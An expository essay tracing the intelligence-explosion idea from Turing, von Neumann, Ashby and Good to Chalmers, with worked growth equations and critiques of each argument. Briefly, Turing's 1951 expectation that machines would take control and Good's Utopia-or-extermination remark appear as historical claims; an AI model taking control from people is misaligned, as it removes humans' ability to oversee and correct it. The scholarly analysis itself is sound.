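# The intelligence-explosion idea of the 1960s: its growth equations and its critics

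## Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

The intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that can design better machines set off rapid growth in machine intelligence. A few mathematicians discussed it in the 1950s and 1960s. The best-known statement of the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

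The metaphor of an "explosion" fits quite different curves. Growth by a steady percentage each year eventually looks explosive. The percentage can also rise from year to year, and under some equations the growing quantity becomes infinite on a definite date. Good made his argument in words, and the people who later wrote equations for it disagreed about which curve follows. Which criticisms matter depends on the curve. For example, the objection that nothing real can become infinite applies only to curves that reach infinity on a definite date.

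### Three growth laws

Let x stand for whatever is growing, such as machine intelligence on some scale, the speed of computers or the number of researchers at work. The expression dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, in units of x per year if t counts years. For example, dx/dt = 0.1x means that x grows at a yearly rate of a tenth of its current size, which is 0.1 a year when x is 1 and 5 a year when x is 50. An equation of this kind, called a differential equation, determines the whole curve once the starting value is known. You could trace the curve by hand by working out the rate, adding one day's growth to x, and repeating. Solving the equation means finding a formula that gives the same curve directly. In the examples below, x always starts at 1.

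Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per year. The standard example is dx/dt = 0.1x, whose solution is x = e^(0.1t), where e ≈ 2.718. The value of x doubles every 6.9 years, regardless of its size.

In double-exponential growth, the yearly growth rate itself rises exponentially. One example is dx/dt = 0.1x(1 + ln x), where ln x is the natural logarithm of x, the power to which e must be raised to give x. It rises slowly, from 0 at x = 1 to 6.9 at a thousand and 13.8 at a million. To solve the equation, let u = 1 + ln x. A small change dx in x changes ln x by dx/x, so u grows at the rate 0.1u, which is exponential growth. If x starts at 1, then u = e^(0.1t) and x = e^(e^(0.1t) − 1). The growth rate of x starts at 10% a year and reaches 27% by year 10 and about 200% by year 30. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) gave the same solution without the factor of 0.1 in *SIMPLER Equations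 for Vinge's Technological Singularity*.

Hyperbolic growth follows a curve such as 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at the finite date T. The equation dx/dt = 0.1x² produces such a curve, and is easiest to solve by tracking 1/x, which falls by a constant 0.1 a year. If x starts at 1, then after t years 1/x equals 1 − 0.1t, so x equals 10/(10 − t). At t = 10, 1/x reaches zero and x becomes infinite.

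| Year | dx/dt = 0.1x | dx/dt = 0.1x(1 + ln x) | dx/dt = 0.1x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.4 | 600 | none |
| 30 | 20 | 190 million | none |

After year 10 the hyperbolic formula yields negative numbers, which describe nothing.

The double exponential, which gives the 190 million in the middle column, is finite at every date, although it is commonly thought to reach infinity. By year 100 its x has more than 9,500 digits. The confusion probably comes from doubling times, which shrink towards zero under both laws. On the hyperbolic curve the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and the infinite series adds up to 10 years. On the double-exponential curve the first four doublings take about 5.3, 3.4, 2.5 and 2.0 years, and the nth takes roughly 10/(n + 1). The sum of these times grows without limit,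 just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a sceptical post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, gives a doubling time that falls to zero as the requirement for a literal singularity. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the doubling times must also fall fast enough for their sum to be finite. Felten does add that growth faster than exponential need not end in infinity.

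In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, the economists Trammell and Korinek use "Type I growth explosion" for a growth rate that rises without limit and "Type II" for infinite output in finite time. Type I includes double exponentials, but also slower growth. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the quantity grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This eventually outgrows any exponential, but it is far slower than a double exponential and never becomes infinite.

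### When growth becomes infinite

A single test covers all these equations. Write the growth law as dx/dt = f(x), where f is any rule that gives a positive speed for each size. Time is distance divided by speed, so climbing a small step dx takes a time dx/f(x). Adding up the steps from the starting value x₀ to infinity gives the total climbing time:

T = ∫ dx/f(x), from x₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, x becomes infinite at time T; otherwise x stays finite forever. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) states this as an exact equivalence for any positive f without abrupt jumps in steepness. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) credits the result to W. F. Osgood in 1898.

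The first case is f(x) = x. The integral of 1/x from 1 to X is ln X, which grows without limit as X increases, so there is no singularity. Each doubling in size takes the same time, and reaching infinite size would take infinitely many doublings.

For f(x) = x ln x, the integral has to start above 1, for example at 2, because ln 1 is zero and growth would never begin. The table's version uses 1 + ln x to avoid this. The integral up to X is ln(ln X) plus a constant. The double logarithm grows very slowly, reaching only about 5.4 at X = 10^100, but it too grows without limit. Under this law each squaring takes the same time, so x takes as long to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million.

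With f(x) = x², the integral of 1/f(x) from 1 to X is 1 − 1/X, which never exceeds 1. The total time is therefore finite, and the factor of 0.1 in the table's equation makes it ten years instead of one.

Most modellers have used equations of the form dx/dt = k·x^p, where p is the growth exponent. Growth is exponential when p is 1 and slower when p is below 1. When p is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and always reaches infinity in a finite time, which is called a singularity. Starting from x = 1, the singularity occurs at time 1/(k(p − 1)). If k is 0.1, that is year 10 for an exponent of 2, year 100 for 1.1 and year 1,000 for 1.01. Ord objects that modellers chose this family of equations for convenience and that it leaves out a whole class of growth.

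A narrow class of growth laws is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives two checks for whether dx/dt = f(x) has a singularity. For a singularity, f(x)/x must grow without limit (strictly, this holds for an f that rises without wild swings), and it is enough if f grows at least as fast as some power of x above 1. The function x ln x meets the first condition but not the second, and it produces no singularity. Squaring the logarithm can produce one, since dx/dt = 0.1x(1 + ln x)², starting from x = 1, goes to infinity in year 10. Ord thinks a law like x ln x could arise if x were the number of researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of that number, because colleagues help each other a little. Ord also concedes that any tendency for ideas to get harder to find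 could easily push growth out of this narrow class.

A curve with a singularity can stay below one without a singularity until just before it becomes infinite. For example, dx/dt = 0.1x^1.1 becomes infinite in year 100, but at year 50 it has reached only 1,024, while the double exponential in the table has reached about 10^64. An observer in year 50 would surely call the double exponential the explosion. The curve with the singularity overtakes it only in the last tiny fraction of a second before year 100.

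The integral also runs over all sizes up to infinity, including sizes nobody has observed. Weak growth over one range can be offset by stronger growth later, or the reverse. Measurements over a finite range therefore cannot establish or rule out a future singularity unless the modeller already knows the form of f. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

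### What a singularity in a model means

A finite-time singularity is a date at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. On the hyperbolic curve in the table, x passes a million about five minutes before the end of year 10, a billion about a third of a second before it, and a trillion about a third of a millisecond before it. If x measures the ability of machines that somebody has to design, build and switch on, the equation must stop describing them some time before the singularity date T, and something the modeller left out must then determine their growth.

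Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reads the infinities this way and compares them with those in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. Those infinities show where the theories stop applying, but physicists do not discard the theories because of them. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible. Even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose books popularized the phrase "the singularity", called discussions of infinity "not relevant" in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*.

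The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose 2007 paper Sandberg discusses, argued that in any plausible model, knowledge must neither become infinite in finite time nor start from zero at a finite date in the past. Among the power laws, exponents above 1 fail the first condition and exponents below 1 fail the second, so only p = 1, exponential growth, meets both. Sandberg replies that the argument assumes the equation holds for all time, which is a strong assumption for a rough model of a complicated process. His reply seems right. The same standard would rule out an exponential model of bacteria in a dish, since the bacteria would soon outweigh the Earth. A hyperbolic model is useful if it fits better than an exponential over the range where people have data. It may fit for a short time yet across a very large range of sizes.

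A quantity can become infinite harmlessly because of the scale used to measure it. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors a year, and engineers reduce that number by one each year. After t years, the average time between errors is 1/(10 − t) years, a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 10, when the machine has simply stopped making mistakes at that task. Ord uses mean time between failures to warn that some measures of machine ability can become infinite while other abilities stay the same.

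### The logistic curve

The usual picture of how growth ends is the logistic or S-shaped curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838 for populations. It adds a damping factor to the exponential law:

dx/dt = 0.1x(1 − x/K).

K is the ceiling on x. While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is very nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where x is half of K, and then slows until x settles just under K. Sandberg applies the equation to knowledge, with K as the total amount there is to find out. With a ceiling of 1,000 and a starting value of 1, the equation gives the following values.

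| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| 30 | 20.1 | 19.7 |
| 50 | 148 | 129 |
| 70 | 1,097 | 523 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 957 |

After thirty years of growth the two curves differ by 2%, less than the error in most measurements of interest. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* (a sigmoid is any S-shaped curve) argues that the problem is worse than this, because the logistic equation is only one form of damping. In other processes the damping may set in abruptly, from a cause that had no effect on the early data, and then even perfect early measurements would not reveal the ceiling. Knowing the cause can help where curve-fitting can't. For example, the size of the population limits how many people an epidemic can infect. Hyperbolic and double-exponential growth can level off in the same way, with a damping term that starts out negligible.

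METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading systems and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison was uneven because METR had fitted the logarithms of the figures. Ge and colleagues granted that data alone could not exclude either curve. The next system released showed that they had placed the levelling-off too early, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounted in May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation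 and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the series in October, when it ran to May 2026, and did not challenge its exponential growth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for an upward bend in four measures of AI ability. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to the measures and checked how well each curve predicted data held back from the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. This acceleration could fit a hyperbola, a double exponential, or one exponential giving way to a steeper one. In the first table, the hyperbola and the double exponential are still within 5% of each other at year 5.

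## First arguments for self-accelerating machines, 1951–1959

Mathematicians and brain scientists of the 1950s made four claims that later readers have often merged: machines will outthink people, machines can reproduce or improve themselves, technology in general is accelerating, and improvement feeds back on itself and runs away. Only the last is the intelligence explosion, and the other three can all be true without it. A machine might outthink everyone and still be unable to design its own successor. Living things have reproduced and adapted for billions of years, usually with little difference between one generation and the next. Technology can accelerate just because more people work on it.

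Good stated the full feedback claim in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The earlier texts contain parts of it. A remark linked to the mathematician John von Neumann is not about machine intelligence, though people often cite it as an early forecast of the intelligence explosion.

### Turing and Good in 1951

Good's interest in thinking machines dated from the war. From 1941 he worked under the mathematician Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. They worked on breaking German naval ciphers and also talked about chess-playing machines. Most people expected much less of computers. Good recalled in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that in 1946 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman suggested to him that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper".

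In his 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing described a machine that would learn from a teacher and from an indexed memory of its own experiences, with a random element to vary its behaviour. He argued that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. But he did not suggest that the machines would design better ones, and he gave no reason why their improvement should speed up.

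Turing had come closer to describing a runaway process a year earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he compared the mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. Below a critical size, each neutron in the pile releases fewer than one further neutron on average, and the reaction dies out. Above that size, the reaction grows. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

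If each idea leads to m new ones on average, a single idea leads to 1 + m + m² + … ideas in all, which adds up to 10 when m is 0.9. When m is 1.1, the number of new ideas rises by 10% a round, reaches 117 in the fiftieth round and keeps rising. This growth is exponential, but m stays the same throughout, so a machine could be supercritical in Turing's sense without improving its own ability to produce ideas.

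Also in 1951, Good reviewed *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, a book by the British physicist D. R. Hartree, in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. Hartree kept an open mind on whether machines would ever think for themselves, in the sense of handling symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. Good (1951) replied that if any future machine could do this, then presumably machines designed before 1948 could too, given the right program and a supply of random numbers. He added that a machine would probably go from being a human's intellectual inferior to being their intellectual superior if it "could do its own programming".

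Good later cited this review as one of three earlier sources for the intelligence explosion, but in it he described only a threshold for machines to outthink people. The threshold is well chosen, because a machine that writes its own programs might write one that makes it a better programmer. Good did not make that argument in 1951. He left the subject after two sentences, remarking that such speculation would not suit a book so matter-of-fact.

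### Machines that build machines

Von Neumann approached the subject through a puzzle about complexity. Living things copy themselves without becoming simpler, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones. Yet it seems that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to follow that description.

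In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a paper he read in 1948, von Neumann described a machine that could reproduce itself, made of three parts and a set of coded instructions. Part A builds whatever machine the instructions describe. Part B copies instructions. Part C, the controller, has A build the new machine and B copy the instructions, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe A, B and C, the new machine is a complete replica and can make another. The design avoids an endless series of descriptions within descriptions because A follows the instructions, while B copies them without interpreting them. The offspring inherits any change in the instructions, much as an organism inherits a mutation.

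In a lecture given in December 1949 and first printed in 1966, von Neumann drew a conclusion that sounds much like Good's. He said that machines below a critical size, probably in the millions of elementary parts, can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that size the process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others that are more complex and more capable. Von Neumann called what grows "complication" and described it as the ability to do difficult and involved things, but he admitted that he could not yet define or measure it.

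Von Neumann's argument goes beyond the claim that machines can reproduce themselves, because the improvement can continue from one generation to the next. It still falls short of an intelligence explosion. In his scheme, machines can become more complex through inherited changes to their instructions, as in evolution, without having to understand their own design. He also gave no reason why more capable machines should make larger or quicker improvements, and biological evolution, which meets his condition, took billions of years.

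In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch (1952) retold the argument of the 1948 paper while asking whether machines that learn chess by playing could acquire something like ethics. He added that von Neumann's machine, if it could learn, could make other machines "better adapted to its environment". He used this idea to explain the past, suggesting that humans are robots descended from simpler robots, all the way back to "the primordial slime". It looks like a forecast of machines designing ever better machines only when taken out of context, and a machine better adapted to its environment need not be better at building machines.

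Nobody could run von Neumann's design at the time. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, one machine with its instruction tape needed about 200,000 cells in his grid model, and a simplified version first ran in the 1990s. Meanwhile, the Norwegian-Italian scientist Nils Aall Barricelli tried a much simpler kind of machine evolution on a real computer. He had begun on graph paper, with whole numbers that copied themselves along a strip of squares and mutated when they collided. The numbers adapted to their surroundings, but he complained that they never became anything more complex. He then changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number nearby.

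In 1953 Barricelli ran the new rules at night on the computer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Cooperating groups of numbers formed, acquired parasites and became better at surviving. On an IBM 704 in 1959 and 1960, he made rival groups play a simple game, Tac Tix, for each contested square. The share of groups that played with any skill rose in several runs, but the results varied, and in at least one run a parasite halted the progress. Barricelli's experiments were probably the closest anyone came in the 1950s to testing self-improving machines. The groups improved without a runaway, because playing Tac Tix well won a group more space but did not make it any better at producing useful mutations.

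### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

A common argument against superhuman machines was that a machine can do only what its designer made it do, and so can't outdo the designer. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, answered that intelligence is a matter of selection, since producing ideas is easy and the difficulty lies in picking out the right one. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a given short equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second.

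Ashby argued that people can amplify selection by doing it in two stages. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit choice. A secretary who then looks up the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a choice of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can specify what would count as a solution and build a device that tries random arrangements until one meets the specification. Ashby had already built a small example, the Homeostat, made of four interconnected boxes with needles. Whenever the needles would not settle at the centre, the machine tried other settings from a random collection of about 300,000 until they did. Ashby had not worked out in advance which settings would succeed.

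Ashby also calculated how far intelligence might be amplified. A worker who controls a thousand horsepower has about 10,000 times the power of human muscles, and the same ratio applied to intelligence would give an IQ of a million. That figure means little, because an IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. Ashby noted that tests had found nobody above 200.

The more serious question was how long the search would take. Ashby illustrated it with a chess position in which each side has ten men and each man has six possible moves. He put the number of ways to play the next two moves on each side at 6^40, which would take a machine that checked a million a second nearly a billion billion years. He miscounted, because a chess player moves only one man per turn. With about 60 possible moves per turn, there are about 13 million four-turn sequences, which the same machine would check in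 13 seconds. Search time is still a general concern, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of turns.

Ashby's other example, which is sound, is a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. If the machine can test only complete combinations, it may have to try 100^1000 of them. If it can test each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby hoped that many social and economic problems would be partly separable in this way.

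Ashby's paper thus gives a mechanism for machines that outthink their designers, which Turing's lecture had largely taken for granted. It contains no feedback, because Ashby never applied an amplifier to designing a better one. If he had, the length of the search would have mattered even more. Designing an amplifier is also a problem with many components, and a machine's speed in solving it would depend on how separable those components were.

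### Von Neumann and the "essential singularity"

Von Neumann died in 1957. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, his friend the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on as before.

This is the claim that technology in general accelerates. The passage mentions neither computers nor machine intelligence, although von Neumann worked on both and Ulam described his work on computing and automata elsewhere in the obituary. Ulam wrote only that the conversation "centered on" the subject, so it isn't clear which man chose the words. Von Neumann's 1949 lecture, which concerns a different process, is much better evidence of what he thought machines could do.

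In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function of complex numbers comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, no matter how small the region around the point. The function e^(1/t) behaves this way near t = 0. The hyperbola 1/(T − t) has a milder kind of singularity, called a pole, at t = T. Both men knew the difference, but the phrase in the obituary is a figure of speech about history and is not based on an equation. An equation in which world population became infinite on a particular date followed in 1960.

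### Good's lecture at IBM

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a published lecture, is mostly about the perceptron, a learning network developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In its simplest form, a grid of sensory points feeds a layer of association units through random connections, and these units feed two response units. A unit with x active excitatory inputs and y active inhibitory inputs sends out (x − y)v, where v is the unit's current "value". An experimenter trains the network by choosing which response sends back a reinforcement, which raises v in the units connected to that response.

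Good found little reliable evidence of what the perceptron could do. It seemed able to tell whether a shape was in the left or right half of the grid, and it was rumoured to be able to tell squares from circles. Rosenblatt appeared to have withdrawn all his theorems about it. Other researchers had programmed general-purpose computers to play checkers and chess and to prove theorems in logic and geometry, with what Good called "some limited success".

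From this modest base he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1988. The guess assumed that such a brain would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. The human cortex's roughly five billion neurons were a reason for doubt. But he also reasoned that electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that engineers could select good designs intelligently, whereas evolution had worked blindly.

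Good also defined learning in a way that applies to machines. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for achieving it learns if it uses experience to modify the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modification is itself a procedure, which Good called "of type II". If experience improves this method too, the organisation is learning at type II, and there can be higher types above it. For example, a chess player who abandons a losing opening has learned in the ordinary way, while one who discovers that replaying lost games teaches more than reading chess books, and changes how they study, has learned at type II.

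Good wrote no equation for this, but an invented example shows how much type II learning adds. If skill starts at 1 and ordinary learning adds 0.1 a year, skill after t years is 1 + 0.1t. If type II learning also raises the yearly gain by 0.01 every year, skill becomes 1 + 0.1t + 0.005t². If the yearly gain instead rises each year by 0.01 times the current skill, so that a more skilful learner's rate of learning increases faster, skill grows exponentially, as e^(0.1t).

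| Year | Ordinary learning | Type II learning added | Skill feeds back into learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 4 | 8.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 11 | 61 | 22,026 |

Adding any fixed number of further types (III, IV and so on) in the same way only adds higher powers of t, which an exponential eventually outgrows. Infinitely many types could produce the exponential, since 1 + 0.1t + 0.005t² is the start of the infinite series for e^(0.1t). A machine whose skill feeds back into its own learning needs only two levels to grow exponentially. Type II learning is therefore not an explosion in itself, and Good did not present it as one. He introduced it while discussing the layers of the cortex, which he thought might correspond to successively higher types of learning.

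A machine that improves itself must recognise an improvement. Good saw that an automaton able to detect a better way of classifying its experiences could reward itself, and so sometimes improve without any outward response. He knew how to write a test for better classifications of simple data, such as points that fall into clusters. For harder cases, he proposed that the machine should favour simple hypotheses and then apply Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence, which he and Turing had used to break ciphers. He conceded that no good measure of simplicity yet existed.

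Near the end of the lecture, Good supposed that someone had spent perhaps $100 million designing a machine that was good enough to design an even better one. At this point, he wrote, an "explosion" will "clearly" occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He therefore thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

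Here each machine's intelligence goes into designing the next, a loop missing from the earlier texts. But the conclusion does not follow as "clearly" as Good says. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine then designs a better one, yet none is more than 20% better than the first. An explosion requires improvements that do not shrink too fast, and in 1958 Good gave no reason to expect that. He also left out how long each design would take and who would pay for the later machines. He returned to the argument in 1962 and 1965.

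Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size". He expected only a very short transition then between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. An atomic pile has a critical size because neutrons escape through its surface, and a larger pile has less surface for its volume. Good offered no comparable reason for brains, and his prediction failed. Machines that played chess, translated texts and recognised pictures were in wide use long before any machine could design a better one. Good would probably have welcomed this, since he urged researchers to keep simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

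## Good's argument of 1962 and 1965

In his IBM lecture, Good went from a machine that designs machines to an "explosion" in a few sentences. He gave the steps more fully in two later texts. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* is a short essay in *The Scientist Speculates*, a 1962 anthology that Good helped edit. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* was published in 1965 but grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, so he worked on both at about the same time. Most of the 1965 paper is a theory of how brains store meanings and recall memories. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the beginning.

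### The "baby Newton"

A human baby, Good reasoned in 1962, is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million passed in human form. Evolution had therefore done most of its work long before there were people, and he suspected that engineers would find the same. Their main problem was perhaps to match the intelligence latent in a small lizard, which can't play draughts at all. Computers already played draughts, so he evidently did not think that was the hard part. His argument then runs as follows:

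1. People build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
2. At many times the expense, they can probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby.
3. For a small percentage more, they can reach the level of a "baby Newton", or better.
4. They educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.
5. Science then develops explosively.

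In a note, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever occurred in any science. He expected medicine, for example, to make giant strides every month. This conclusion is more modest than it sounds, because a single round of redesign could be enough. If the baby Newton designed a successor cheap enough to build by the thousand, a few thousand of them working tirelessly might well speed up science beyond all precedent, even if no machine ever improved the design again. Good's essay does not describe what the second machine would design, but his conclusion does not depend on that.

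The evolutionary argument for starting with a lizard is weak. Evolution did not have intelligence as a goal, so the time it took to produce a lizard is a poor measure of how hard it would be to build that intelligence deliberately. The claim that going from a baby to a baby Newton takes few extra resources has better support, although Good did not mention this evidence. Newton's brain consisted of the same kinds of cells as anyone else's and must have needed about as much energy. But this supports the claim only as far as Newton, because there is no natural example of a mind far beyond his that needed only slightly more resources.

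### The ultraintelligent machine

In 1965 Good left out the lizard and reasoned from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. By definition it far surpasses every human at designing machines, as at any other intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine designs a better one still, and so on.
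5. The result is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left readers to infer the repetition. He also did not explain why a machine that is better than people at designing machines should be able to design one more intelligent than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the reason in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that surpasses people at design can design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine people can design. Since people designed the machine itself, it is no more intelligent than the best they can design. It can therefore design something more intelligent than itself.

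Good's argument works for the first successor, with one reservation. His definition compares the machine with single human beings, "any man however clever", but a large team would presumably build it, over years and with the help of other computers. A machine cleverer than each of a thousand engineers is not necessarily a better designer than all of them together, though many copies of it might be, if someone paid for them.

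The same reasoning applies to the second machine, the third and so on, so each machine is better than the one before. But the total improvement can stay small even if the series never ends, as the shrinking improvements in the last section showed. Good needed a premise about the size of the improvements to conclude that there would be an explosion.

### The premise about returns

The computing specialist B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine with human intelligence when people could already produce human brains by having children. In reply, Good granted that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could make it ultraintelligent "at double the cost".

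Good gave a reason of sorts later in the paper. A baby first has to become familiar with a world of objects and sounds, which he considered more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development. If so, "most of the struggle" in building an ultraintelligent machine would be to reach the intelligence of an ape. In 1962 he had used a lizard instead of an ape, but the idea was the same, that intelligence is very hard to achieve up to some point below the human level and easy after that.

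Even if Good was right, his premise covers only what human designers gain by doubling their budget once. An explosion depends on how much better each machine is than the one that designed it. The first ultraintelligent machine might design a successor 50% better than itself, or only 0.5% better, and the premise is compatible with both.

Good came closest to giving a reason for expecting large improvements in a remark about neural networks. He supposed that money and complication could take the place of ingenuity in design, so that a well-designed machine of 10^9 components might be as good as a carelessly designed one of 10^13. Ingenuity can then also take the place of components, which provides a mechanism for feedback. A more intelligent designer gets the same performance from fewer components and can use the components saved to build a more intelligent machine.

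This mechanism can also run out. A 10,000-fold saving is a little over 13 halvings, so if each machine's design needed half as many components as the last, the saving would be used up after 13 or 14 rounds. Further progress would then require still better designs, better components or more components. Good offered the two figures only as an illustration and did not apply them to successive machines.

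Good had an excuse for not going further. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, he wrote in his introduction, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement a page or so later that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Nobody can be sure how much each machine will improve on the last if the way the later machines work is impossible to guess.

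Neither text contains a growth equation, and neither do Good's earlier statements of 1951 and 1959. The many formulas in the 1965 paper deal with the probability that a library document is the one a reader wants, the information that one event gives about another, and the tendency of one group of neurons to set off another. The paper comes closest to a growth law when it discusses biology. The cortex has about 2^32 neurons, and Good wondered whether each neuron gains one inhibitory connection each time the number of cells doubles as the brain grows.

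Good's only remark about a growth law for artificial intelligence is in the 1962 essay, where he expected work on the subject to "expand exponentially during say the next eight years" but gave no rate. His reason was that better programming languages let people modify a program in minutes instead of weeks, not that machines would design other machines. He expected the growth to level off but found it hard to see where the saturation point would be.

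### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers restated the argument in a form that shows where the missing premise belongs. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argued that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. By "soon" he meant within decades, which he considered conservative.

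Good's claim about doubling the cost concerns the step from AI to AI+. For that step, Chalmers relied on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He thought that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution were probably extendible. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Nor is brain emulation, the detailed simulation of an existing brain, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. If the machine of ordinary ability is a neuron-by-neuron copy of a person, Good's claim may therefore fail, because twice the money may buy only two such copies. The claim is more plausible for the kind of machine Good mainly had in mind, a large artificial neural network that learns from reinforcement.

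The explosion itself is the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers called the "most crucial assumption" behind this step the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good had assumed something like it without saying so. Chalmers saw three ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

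The table shows how the third possibility affects a machine that starts with an intelligence of 1. It also includes an intermediate case, in which each round's gain is 10% divided by the round number.

| Gains in successive rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 2.6 | 13,781 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 | 1.67 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

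Intelligence grows without limit if the percentage gains add up to infinity, and otherwise it stays below some ceiling. The halving gains add up to 20%, which compounds to 21%. The gains in the middle row add up to infinity, but so slowly that it makes little practical difference. A machine 100 times as intelligent as the first would arrive in round 49 with steady gains of 10%, but only after about 60 billion billion rounds with the gains in the middle row. Anything worth calling an explosion therefore requires the gains to stay fairly large over the first few dozen rounds, not just to continue forever.

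Chalmers defended the thesis by weakening it. In his version, it has to hold only for some class of systems whose members can always produce a better member of the same class, and it does not have to hold for every size of increase. It also has to last only for enough rounds to reach superintelligence, for which he suggested a hundred as an example.

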